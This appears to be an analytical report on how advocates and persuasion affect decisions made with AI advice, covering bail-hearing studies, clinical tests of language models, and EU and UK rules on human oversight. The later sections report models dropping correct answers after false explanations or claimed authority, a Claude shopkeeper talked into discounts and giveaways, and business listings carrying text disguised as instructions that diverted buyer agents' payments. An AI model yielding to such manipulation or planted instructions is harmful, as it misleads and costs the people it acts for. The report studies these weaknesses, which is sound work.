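A well-informed salesperson might lead decision-makers to overrule 30 percentage points more of the AI's wrong recommendations but only two points more of its right ones.

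| Pitch | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right recommendations overruled | Mistakes fixed per 1,000 | Mistakes added per 1,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 60 | 85 | 82.5% |
| Equally persuasive either way | 50% | 20% | 75 | 170 | 75.5% |
| Persuasive mainly when the AI is wrong | 70% | 12% | 105 | 102 | 85.3% |

Before hearing the salesperson, the decision-maker is less accurate than the AI alone. The informed pitch improves her accuracy by almost three points, which leaves her barely more accurate than the AI.

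The persuasion experiments look more like the second row than the third. Paid human advisers moved investors about as far towards the worse fund as towards the better one. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, amateurs won about twice as often with true answers as with false ones. But a pitch that favoured true answers by that ratio would help only if the AI were right in less than about two thirds of disputed cases. Both comparisons are rough because neither experiment set the human against an AI.

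### Which recommendations an advocate disputes

A salesperson has no reason to argue when the AI recommends buying his machine, so the q in the formula must be the AI's accuracy on the recommendations he disputes. This may be very different from its overall accuracy.

Suppose the AI recommends buying 600 machines and is right about 95% of them, and recommends against 400 others and is right about 70% of those. Its overall accuracy is 85%. The salesperson disputes only the 400 rejections, so the pitch avoids lowering accuracy if the manager is at least 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong rejection as a right one. If the AI were right about 85% of the rejections, that ratio would have to be 5.7. A pitch that is equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong, with d at 0.10, lowers accuracy on those 400 machines by four points instead of seven. If fewer than half of the AI's rejections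 were right, even a pitch with no facts would raise accuracy.

The salesperson's choice of cases also limits which errors he corrects. In this example, the AI wrongly rejects 120 machines and wrongly recommends 30. He may talk the manager out of some of the 120 mistakes, but he will leave the 30 alone because they earn him commission. A firm that hears only from sellers will therefore tend to buy too much, even if everything they tell it is true.

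The salesperson may be too busy to dispute every rejection by the AI. If he picks the machines he can make the best case for, his visit is a sign that the AI may be wrong. But the manager can't infer anything about the machine from his visit if he picks the ones with the biggest commissions.

### When a biased adviser reveals the truth

Economists have a case for listening to advocates that doesn't depend on the advocates' honesty. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) describes people with a stake in a decision who try to influence it by supplying information that the decision-maker can verify. They can hide evidence but cannot fake it.

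Suppose an independent laboratory gives each machine a reliability score from 1 to 10, and the salesperson can either show the manager the certificate or withhold it. A salesperson with a 10 will show it, so if he shows nothing, the manager can conclude that the score is at most 9. A salesperson with a 9 will therefore show his certificate too, so that she doesn't assume his machine is worse. The same reasoning applies to an 8, a 7 and so on down to 1. A manager who assumes the worst about anything withheld can learn the score from a single salesperson, even though he is biased.

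A more trusting manager might assume that a machine with no certificate is average, with a score of about 5.5. Salespeople whose machines score from 1 to 5 will then withhold their certificates, and she will overrate those machines. A rival manufacturer who can get hold of such a certificate would be happy to show it to her.

Milgrom and Roberts found, though, that competition is not generally enough to protect a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can work if the competitors' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two machine manufacturers have opposed interests over which machine the manager buys, but neither wants her to realize she doesn't need one.

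Lying takes some effort and can lose a salesperson later orders, so most sales claims fall somewhere between a certificate that nobody can forge and cheap talk, where lying has no consequences. In Vaccari's (2023) model of this middle ground, the decision-maker can get the full benefit of what her advisers know only if she believes something implausible, that an adviser who does something unexpected has deliberately acted against his own interest.

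#### How good the checking has to be

A salesperson's claim can be useful even if it can be faked, but the manager has to catch nearly all the false ones. Suppose the AI recommends against 1,000 machines and is right about 850 of them. The AI's records show that earlier versions of each machine had a fault, and the salesperson always says that the manufacturer has fixed it. This is true of 40% of the machines the AI is wrong about and 5% of those it is right about. The manager checks each claim and overrules the AI unless she finds that the claim is false.

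| Share of false claims she catches | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 43 | 86.8% |
| 98% | 62 | 59 | 85.3% |
| 90% | 69 | 123 | 79.6% |
| Half | 105 | 446 | 50.9% |

She must catch nearly 98% of the false claims to beat the AI's 85%. If she catches nine in ten, which sounds like careful work, she would do better not to listen at all. The reason is that the AI is usually right, so false claims outnumber true ones by almost nine to one. (Some false claims do lead her to buy a machine that is worth having for other reasons, which is why the number of mistakes fixed rises as her checking gets worse.)

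A real buyer who found that half of a salesperson's claims were false would soon stop believing the rest, and few salespeople would make the same claim about every machine. But the calculation shows why it matters so much whether a claim can be tested. If the salesperson told the truth, the manager would get the result in the top row without checking any claims.

### Why two advocates may find more than one investigator

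The argument so far assumes that the advocates already have the evidence. Usually someone has to find it, which gives a separate reason for hearing people who take sides. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains and extends an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), which starts from the difficulty of paying people to look for information. A firm can see what it decided more easily than how hard anyone searched, so it has to tie rewards to the decision.

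Suppose a firm could buy a second machine, sell the one it has, or change nothing. There may be evidence that demand is growing, which would favour buying, and evidence that it is shrinking, which would favour selling. Looking for either kind takes 100 dollars' worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If the firm finds both kinds or neither, it changes nothing.

Suppose the firm hires one neutral investigator and pays her a bonus if the evidence leads to a change. If she looks for one kind of evidence, she has a 40% chance of the bonus. If she looks for both, her chance is only 48%, because the second search may turn up something that cancels out the first. The bonus has to be $1,250 for those extra eight percentage points to justify the second search, so the firm pays $600 on average. If each search succeeded more than half the time, no bonus would persuade her to do both.

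Suppose the firm hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus if it buys and one who earns a bonus if it sells. Each has a 24% chance of earning the bonus if both search, and no chance without searching. A bonus of about 417 dollars is enough to make each advocate search, so the firm pays 200 dollars on average for the same information.

The manager hears a paid advocate for only one side. The salesperson's commission rewards looking for every fact in the machine's favour, but nobody is paid to look for facts against it. Her firm's AI doesn't find those missing facts, since it works from the firm's records and won't ring other customers to ask about breakdowns unless someone has built it to. The argument for paid advocates is weaker where the relevant facts are already in the data, because an AI doesn't need a bonus to consider both sides.

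Even two opposed advocates may not keep searching. Beniers and colleagues point out that if evidence emerges over time, one may give up once the other has found something. They suggest having the advocates take turns, as when a government ministry first argues for a larger budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The firm then pays less for the information, but it decides more slowly or learns less.

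A single biased expert can also be valuable. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016) show that decisions may be more precise when based on such an expert's advice than on information the decision-maker gathers herself, even when the expert is no better at gathering it.

### The cost of having someone to persuade

The case against hearing advocates, which none of these arguments addresses, is that much of their effort takes time and isn't useful. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that when managers have discretion over decisions that affect employees, the employees waste time trying to influence them. A well-designed organisation therefore limits that discretion, especially where a decision matters a lot to the people competing over it but little to the organisation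 as a whole.

Suppose two machines differ in value to the firm by 200 dollars, and each salesperson would earn 2,000 dollars from the sale. Both have good reason to spend days trying to persuade the manager, and her time could cost the firm more than the 200 dollars it would lose by picking the wrong machine. The firm would do better to buy whichever machine the AI ranks higher and refuse to hear from the salespeople. If the wrong machine could cost it 50,000 dollars, hearing them may be worth the manager's time.

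Milgrom and Roberts (1988) add that attempts to influence decisions can make the decisions worse as well as wasting time. An organisation can respond by restricting access to the people who decide, by changing the criteria they use, or by paying people in a way that makes influence less attractive. In their analysis, an efficient organisation uses pay only as a last resort. Powell (2013) argues more broadly, in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, that rigid practices that otherwise seem inefficient can be the best choice. A rule that nobody may overrule the AI on small purchases would be an example.

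These theories are mainly about people inside an organisation. The firm does not directly bear the cost of an outside salesperson's wasted hours, although the manufacturer has to recover that cost, probably through its prices.

Lobbying can also do harm while conveying real information. In the model in Battaglini and Bénabou's *Political Activism, Trust, and Coordination*, a single lobbyist gives a policy-maker valuable information but always leaves society worse off. So even if salespeople tell managers useful things, it doesn't follow that firms should let them in.

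Talking to someone can also make a decision-maker worse at judging. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) found that unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer follows no fixed set of questions, can make predictions less accurate while making people more confident in them. A sales meeting is similar, except that the salesperson steers much of the conversation. If a meeting mostly makes the manager surer of her own judgement, she will overrule the AI more often whether it is right or wrong.

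### Defence lawyers at bail hearings

The best field test of adding an advocate comes from a court where the decision-makers also had an algorithm's advice. *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2022) covers 4,091 hearings in Pittsburgh between April 2019 and March 2020. The county had enough public defenders for only about half of its evening, night and weekend shifts. The researchers drew up a schedule that changed every two weeks, so hearings in the same weekly time slot sometimes had a public defender and sometimes didn't.

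Before each hearing, the judge saw a risk assessment that recommended release, release with conditions such as supervision, or detention. The algorithm recommended some form of release for about three quarters of defendants. It never recommended cash bail, but judges set it about half the time. Prosecutors took no part, but when a public defender was on duty, the defender talked to the judge while the judge was reading the paperwork and deciding.

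| Outcome | No lawyer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required no cash bail for release | 49.0% | 59.7% |
| Judge was at least as lenient as the algorithm's advice | 71.4% | 80.1% |
| Defendant went to jail within three days | 45.4% | 40.6% |
| Defendant was in jail 14 days later | 30.3% | 29.6% |
| Defendant missed the next hearing | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Police charged defendant with a new low-grade theft felony within 180 days | 2.0% | 5.5% |
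| Police charged defendant with any new crime within 180 days | 21.9% | 25.1% |

The differences in how many defendants were in jail after 14 days, missed a hearing or faced a new charge of any kind could be due to chance. The effect on jail faded because defendants who couldn't pay their bail usually got a second hearing within three days, where they all had a lawyer.

The lawyers mostly argued for what the algorithm recommended. Judges were harsher than the algorithm advised in 28.6% of cases without a lawyer and 19.9% of cases with one. These figures imply that the algorithm had recommended about nine of the 11 extra releases per 100 defendants. An advocate can therefore reduce overrides as well as cause them, depending on whether the AI's advice supports the advocate's position. For example, if the AI recommended the salesperson's machine but the purchasing manager disliked it, the salesperson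 might tell her to trust the AI.

The lawyers could give a judge facts, such as that a defendant had a job to go to or could live away from the alleged victim. But they could also simply urge the judge to follow the risk assessment, and some spoke to the judge without having met the defendant. The main results combine these cases, so they don't show how much of the effect came from new information.

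It is also unclear whether the judges' decisions became more accurate. Missed hearings didn't clearly increase, but they are weak evidence of the lawyers' effect because most happened after the difference in jail had disappeared. The rise in theft charges is harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues estimate that the lawyers reduced jail time for only about 15% of defendants, by about two days each. Two extra days of freedom can't explain so many extra thefts over six months. If all the extra charges came from that 15%, nearly a quarter of those defendants would have faced a new theft charge they would otherwise have avoided. That seems high, and since the researchers looked at several types of crime, the estimate may be partly due to chance. They also suggest that time in jail or paying bail might have deterred some people from offending.

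Even if the increase is real, the lawyers may have been worth having. The extra thefts would outweigh the reduction in jail time only if each theft did at least eight times as much harm as a day in detention. In a survey that the researchers cite, the typical person would spend only one day in jail to avoid a burglary, and a burglary is usually worse than these thefts.

#### Lawyers elsewhere

Two newer trials found smaller effects. In *The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance*, Naufal, Patterson and colleagues (2025) studied 8,234 hearings in two Texas counties, randomly choosing the days on which defendants had a lawyer. The magistrates couldn't see defendants' criminal records and relied mainly on warrants and the sworn statements supporting the arrests. The lawyers talked to each defendant for about nine minutes before the hearing, asking about work and family.

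In both counties, bail was somewhat lower on days with lawyers. The share of defendants with bail of $2,000 or less, including those who had to pay nothing up front, was about four percentage points higher on those days in Hays County and seven points higher in Potter County. Defendants got out of jail faster in Potter but not in Hays, where magistrates seem to have set more conditions in exchange for lower bail. Hays magistrates imposed at least one condition on 51.7% of defendants on days with lawyers and 35.8% on other days.

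Lawyers seem to have had less effect in Texas than in Pittsburgh, even though the Texas magistrates knew very little. If lawyers worked only by supplying facts, we might expect them to matter most where magistrates know least. Perhaps the Pittsburgh lawyers benefited from being able to point to an algorithm that agreed with them, but the courts differed in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

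A programme in Philadelphia comes closer to separating facts from advocacy. *Enhanced Public Defense Improves Pretrial Outcomes and Reduces Racial Disparities* (Heaton, 2021) describes how magistrates there set bail after rapid hearings with limited information. The city's public defenders began sending "bail advocates" to interview defendants soon after arrest, which gave the lawyers more details about each person. Defendants' outcomes improved. Public defenders were already part of the system, so the improvement suggests that better information has an effect beyond that of having someone to argue. The separation is incomplete, though, because the lawyers could still choose which details to mention.

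These lawyers had a professional duty to argue for the defendant, but unlike a salesperson, none of them earned a commission for winning a particular hearing.

### An argument with no new facts

Researchers can study persuasion with almost no new information by having an AI explain its own predictions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. For each of 20 cases, participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only these, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o wrote the explanations from the same facts that participants saw, so they added arguments but little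 new information.

Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. A persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and an extremely persuasive one seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

A further analysis suggests that the explanations increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as how often they followed right ones, even though participants learned the correct answer after each case. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive (about 23%, compared with about 31% in the other groups), but this difference could be due to chance.

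The pitch calculation helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. Here, the AI argued for its own prediction, so its arguments reduced overrides instead of increasing them. If they reduce overrides of right and wrong predictions by the same amount, d, then accuracy rises by d × (2q − 1), where q is the share of predictions the AI gets right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a five-point reduction in overrides would raise accuracy by only two points, probably too small a gain to detect in this experiment. If the arguments increased trust in wrong predictions more than in right ones, that gain could disappear.

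When an AI is usually right, pressure to follow it can therefore improve decisions, just as pressure to overrule it makes them worse. Neither kind of pressure makes people better at recognising the AI's mistakes. A firm that made its AI more persuasive might see its buyers' accuracy rise and wrongly conclude that the buyers had understood the AI's reasons.

### Judging the claims in a pitch

While she is listening to a sales pitch, the manager can't measure how it affects her decisions to override the AI. But for each claim, she can ask whether the AI already considered it, whether she can test it before signing, and whether anyone would benefit from telling her if it were false.

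| What the salesperson says | Does the AI lack this? | Can she check it in time? | Who might contradict him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our engineers arrive within an hour" | Probably | Yes, by calling existing customers | A rival manufacturer |
| "We have fixed the fault in the old model" | Yes, if its records are old | Yes, with a test or an independent certificate | A rival manufacturer |
| "Your AI undervalues machines like this" | This is a claim about the AI itself | Partly, from earlier purchases | Whoever runs the AI |
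| "The price goes up on Monday" | Probably | Often not | Usually nobody |
| "I would buy it for my own factory" | It adds almost nothing | No | Nobody |

The first two claims are the best reasons to reconsider the AI's recommendation, if she makes the call or asks for the certificate. The fourth shows why the AI's lack of a piece of information isn't enough reason to reconsider. A deadline may be real and important, but it also discourages her from checking everything else.

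An opponent is most useful for pointing out what the salesperson leaves out. The manager can check every claim the salesperson makes and still not learn that a cheaper machine would do the job, because he has no reason to mention it. A rival who sells the cheaper machine would tell her. If the best choice is to keep the old machine for another year, no seller will tell her that, and she will depend on the AI or a colleague to make the case.

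## Can the seller persuade the AI instead?

The seller can persuade the AI if it receives anything the seller says. If a firm stops its purchasing manager from overruling the AI, the salesperson can try to persuade the AI instead. In experiments, language models have given up correct answers after reading plausible but false arguments, and they have followed people more readily when those people claimed seniority or a good record. They have also accepted many true corrections, so shutting the seller out can also leave the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

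A salesperson can't persuade a system that values machines only from the firm's own records, but such a system also can't account for the manufacturer having fixed an old fault. To use such facts without a manager, the AI has to read quotations, brochures or emails that the seller writes.

### Doctors who disagree with an AI

The most detailed evidence comes from medicine. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 308 clinical cases, each with five possible answers. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71.4% right, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus 75.0% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 80.8%. The researchers then added a line saying that a clinician had chosen a particular answer, and varied only the description of the clinician. The table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer after initially choosing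 a different one.

| Description of the clinician | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 2.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| Attending physician (a senior hospital doctor) | 5.4% | 6.3% | 7.4% |
| Specialist in the field | 12.8% | 5.8% | 14.4% |
| Physician, wrong in nine out of nine earlier cases | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Physician, no record given | 5.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
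| Physician, right in nine out of nine earlier cases | 18.8% | 9.0% | 16.6% |

The models were told that the person had been right nine times in a row and that the AI had been wrong each time, but they had no way to check the nine cases. A salesperson who tells the firm's AI that it has always undervalued his machines is making much the same claim, and he needs no evidence to make it. It does make sense to listen more to a specialist, or to someone who has in fact been right nine times in a row.

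The physician's hospital and country also mattered, though neither is much evidence about a single diagnosis. GPT-4o switched more than twice as often for a physician at a leading academic hospital as for one at a rural hospital (6.6% against 2.8%). All three models followed US physicians slightly more than physicians from the other four countries tested.

#### What an argument adds

Explanations had a much larger effect than claims of professional authority. When GPT-4o had answered correctly and the next message only named a wrong answer, it switched to that answer 1.2% of the time. It switched 31.2% of the time when the message included a plausible but false explanation, and 38.7% when the message also claimed professional authority.

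True explanations worked even better than false ones. When GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it switched to the right answer 19.6% of the time if told only that answer, and 93.5% of the time if also given a valid explanation. The advantage of true explanations over false ones was larger than Jones and colleagues found when people advised other people. The comparison is loose, though, because the true explanations came from the medical question bank, while GPT-4o wrote the false ones.

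These rates show what would happen if an advocate disputed every answer, giving a true explanation whenever GPT-4o was wrong and a false one whenever it was right. GPT-4o started this part of the study with 216 cases right and 92 wrong.

| Advocate's message | Mistakes fixed | Mistakes added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Explanation | 86 | 67 | 76% |
| Explanation and claimed authority | 90 | 84 | 72% |

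The explanations would help GPT-4o, but the claim of authority would cancel most of the gain. With that claim, GPT-4o would make about four new mistakes for every extra one it corrected.

The gain also depends on GPT-4o being wrong fairly often. If an AI that was right in 850 of 1,000 cases reacted to explanations the same way, the advocate would fix 140 mistakes and add 265, and accuracy would fall from 85% to 72.5%. Newer models may be better at spotting a false explanation, but Zhu and colleagues report this test only for GPT-4o, the oldest of the three.

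#### Groups and repetition

The newer models did give in to groups, even when the groups offered no reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 2.8% of its correct answers when one physician disagreed and 39.8% when three did. For Qwen3.7-plus, the rates were 2.6% and 28.5%. Adding a statement that the current clinical guideline supported the AI's answer cut all four rates to below 1%. But the models didn't check the guideline, so a seller could presumably claim that it supported a different answer.

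Persistence had a weaker effect. When the researchers told GPT-4o ten times in a row that they disagreed with its correct diagnosis, it changed its answer at least once in 22.7% of cases but often changed it back. After the tenth message, its answer was correct in 86.6% of all these cases.

A firm couldn't find the recommendations that a seller had made wrong by looking for those with low stated confidence. In one high-risk version of the test, a physician with a perfect record persuaded GPT-4o to abandon 15.6% of its correct answers. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 91.5 out of 100 when its final answer was wrong and 92.0 when it was right.

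### Does an AI prefer other algorithms?

An AI that buys for a firm may also have to choose between a person's estimate and another algorithm's. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, tested this in two ways and got conflicting results.

The researchers first asked eight models, in mid-2024, to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The researchers then adapted the experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. For six of the tasks, they showed the models ten past predictions from a human expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One source had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models had to bet 100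 imaginary dollars on one of them, and this time they favoured the algorithm.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regressions imply the following rates of betting on the better source in a typical task.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
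| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The newer models mostly bet on whichever had the better record, and their remaining preference for algorithms could be due to chance. Their stated trust also changed. The average gap between the ratings was close to zero, but all six models now rated the algorithm higher more often than they rated the human higher.

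In *Human aversion?*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) found that an agent built on ChatGPT-4 had a small bias against people when it combined two predictions into one. Out of 100 points of weight, it gave a prediction labelled as human 1.2 to 2.5 points less than an unlabelled one. The algorithm label made almost no difference. If the two predictions were 8,000 dollars apart, like those of the AI and the salesperson in the machine purchase, this bias would move the final figure by only 100 to 200 dollars. Feng and colleagues also conclude that the agent penalised human errors more harshly than algorithmic ones, but the two penalties are nearly the same in their regression for error-prone sources.

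In the same set-up, the agent gave human predictions less weight, but its stated trust in them was not significantly lower. Together with the 2024 bets, this suggests that a firm can't find out whom its AI will follow by asking it.

#### Why the results differ

Differences in what the human advisers supplied may explain why doctors could persuade an AI to abandon correct answers despite the slight bias against humans found elsewhere. The most persuasive doctors supplied reasons, impressive records or the backing of colleagues. The advisers in the other two studies supplied only numbers, and the models were shown how accurate those numbers had been.

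When a doctor gave only an answer, GPT-4o also tended to choose the AI's. Zhu and colleagues showed it its own wrong answer next to a physician's correct one, and it kept the answer labelled as the AI's about 70% of the time. Without the labels, it kept that answer 65% of the time, so most of its preference didn't depend on them. A human label therefore seems to be a small disadvantage, which a seller with a good argument can easily overcome.

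The models' age may also explain some of the disagreement. The strong preference for algorithms in the 2024 bets had largely disappeared 18 months later, and Feng and colleagues tested only one older model.

### AI agents that buy and sell

In the clinical study, the researchers prepared every message in advance. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), real people could say whatever they liked. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, where it chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. The customers were the advocates, since they gained if the AI charged them less.

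Anthropic employees talked the AI running the shop into numerous discounts, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The AI agreed and said it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and the steepest loss came from metal cubes it sold for less than it had paid. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

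Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes a second phase, which used newer Claude models. The AI could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. But several things had changed at once, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it isn't clear how much harder the AI had become to persuade.

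Staff still managed to persuade the AI. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its new manager. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found ways to get free goods from a version of the shop in their newsroom, and *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that the manipulation didn't take long. Many of these customers were trying to trick the AI for fun, which most buyers and sellers would not bother to do, but a salesperson could earn a commission by it.

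#### When the AI is the buyer

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents searched on customers' behalf for restaurants or contractors and dealt with AI agents representing the businesses. Some businesses' descriptions contained invented credentials, false claims about rivals or text disguised as instructions to the buyer's AI.

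Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse, and some tactics diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business. The manipulation was in the product descriptions, so it could affect even a firm that never lets its AI talk to a salesperson.

Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted false claims, took the first offer every time in some conditions, so a firm that tested it only on false claims would have missed this bias. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

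#### When both sides have an AI

The seller can also send an AI to negotiate for him. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and no human approved the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

In two parallel markets that didn't lead to real exchanges, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. Across all the markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. People didn't seem to notice the difference, rating the deals 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 was fair to both sides. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

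The participants were colleagues swapping snowboards and ping-pong balls, with little reason to deceive each other. But if the result also holds for business purchases, a firm whose AI is weaker than the seller's will pay more and think it got a fair price.

### One AI or a hundred managers

An AI is much easier to test than a manager. Zhu and colleagues could run the same case again with a different job title because the model had no memory of the first attempt, whereas a manager would recognise the machine. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of real cases to compare bail judges with an algorithm. A firm could test its AI on thousands of old sales pitches in a day, including some the firm knows to be false, and count how often they change the AI's right and wrong recommendations.

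Such tests cover only the tactics someone has thought of, and a result may not hold for the next version of the model. Correcting a weakness is also harder than finding it. Zhu and colleagues warn against simply making AI harder to persuade, because it would then also reject true corrections. If GPT-4o reacted half as often to every explanation, true or false, the six-point gain from hearing the advocate would shrink to three. For the AI that is right 85% of the time, the loss from hearing the advocate would also halve. To do better, the firm has to make the AI reject false arguments more often than true ones.

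The other drawback of relying on an AI is that every copy has the same weaknesses. Suppose a manufacturer makes the same false claim to 100 firms. If each firm's manager independently has a 20% chance of believing it, about 20 firms will be deceived, and rarely fewer than 12 or more than 28. If all 100 firms use the same AI, and it has a 20% chance of accepting the claim, the average is still 20, but either all the firms will be deceived or none will.

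The manufacturer can also learn more from a success with an AI. If he has five such claims, and each independently has a 20% chance of working on the AI, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Once he finds a claim that works, he can repeat it to every firm, whereas with human managers he would have to find out what works on each one. Real copies of the AI would differ more than this example assumes, since each firm's AI has its own records and instructions. False explanations also changed GPT-4o's answer in only 31% of cases, so a claim that works on one machine may fail on another.

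A second copy of the same AI is therefore a weak check on the first. Anthropic added an AI manager to its shop to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this to the manager running on the same model as the shopkeeper and sharing many of its blind spots.

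Models from different companies also share some weaknesses. All three in the clinical study gave more weight to specialists than to students, and more to three physicians than to one. But the most persuasive source differed between models. When the message claimed only that the AI was wrong, GPT-4o changed more of its correct answers for a hospital review committee than for three physicians, while Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 changed more for the three physicians.

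## How can human review be arranged to keep accuracy?

The most promising approach is to limit human review to cases where the AI is unsure or where someone has a new fact that the firm can check. In an experiment at MIT, people and an AI were most accurate when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. The evidence for other arrangements is mostly indirect, and hardly any of it involves someone trying to persuade the reviewer. The law also requires human review of some decisions, whether or not it raises accuracy.

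### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, explains that the law generally bans these decisions but allows exceptions, for example when a contract requires one or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the decision. The reviewer can then hear from someone who, like a salesperson, gains if the AI's decision changes.

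The European Commission has proposed loosening the ban. The first compromise draft from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council settled its position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

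In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on automated decisions with rules that mostly allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, and these rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards still include human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Under the Act's section on *Automated decision-making*, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

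Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the people who oversee "high-risk" AI, which includes some systems for hiring, education and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, overrule them and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them. The text seems unchanged since the Act passed, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed when it applies. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety laws.

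Article 14 of the AI Act covers the risk that overseers rely too much on AI, but not the risk that they rely on it too little or are pressured by someone with a stake in the outcome. It may also do too little about over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause over-reliance.

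In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public would then get to examine the agencies' reasoning.

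Most of the field studies of overrides support Green's doubts about reviewers, but some bail judges did better than their algorithm, so review doesn't always fail. The studies suggest that a firm should test its review process before relying on it. The purchasing manager's firm can choose any review process, because a machine purchase isn't a decision about a person and an AI that values equipment doesn't appear to be high-risk under the Act.

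### Why hearing people can be worth some lost accuracy

A bank cares how many of its 1,000 loan decisions are right, but each applicant has only one decision. Suppose the AI rejects a woman because her file contains the debts of someone with the same name. She can't correct the mistake if nobody will listen to her. Hearing every rejected applicant might lower the bank's overall accuracy, because some will persuade the reviewer to approve a bad loan. It can still be reasonable to accept lower accuracy so that people can correct mistakes about themselves.

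People also value being heard for its own sake. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) had an experimenter set work goals for students. Students thought the procedure was fairer if they could give their opinion, even if the experimenter had already set the goal, and fairer still if they could give it beforehand.

Complaints can improve later decisions too. If 50 applicants report the same kind of error in their files, the bank can correct the data for everyone, including people who never complained.

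A right to argue favors applicants who argue well. The bank can reduce this advantage by letting applicants point out errors in the record and having staff check them, so that the result depends less on how convincing each applicant sounds.

These reasons apply only weakly to a salesperson. A manufacturer has no claim to a sale comparable to an applicant's interest in a fair decision, so the purchasing manager's firm can decide whether to hear the salesperson mainly by asking whether doing so will help it buy better machines.

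### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

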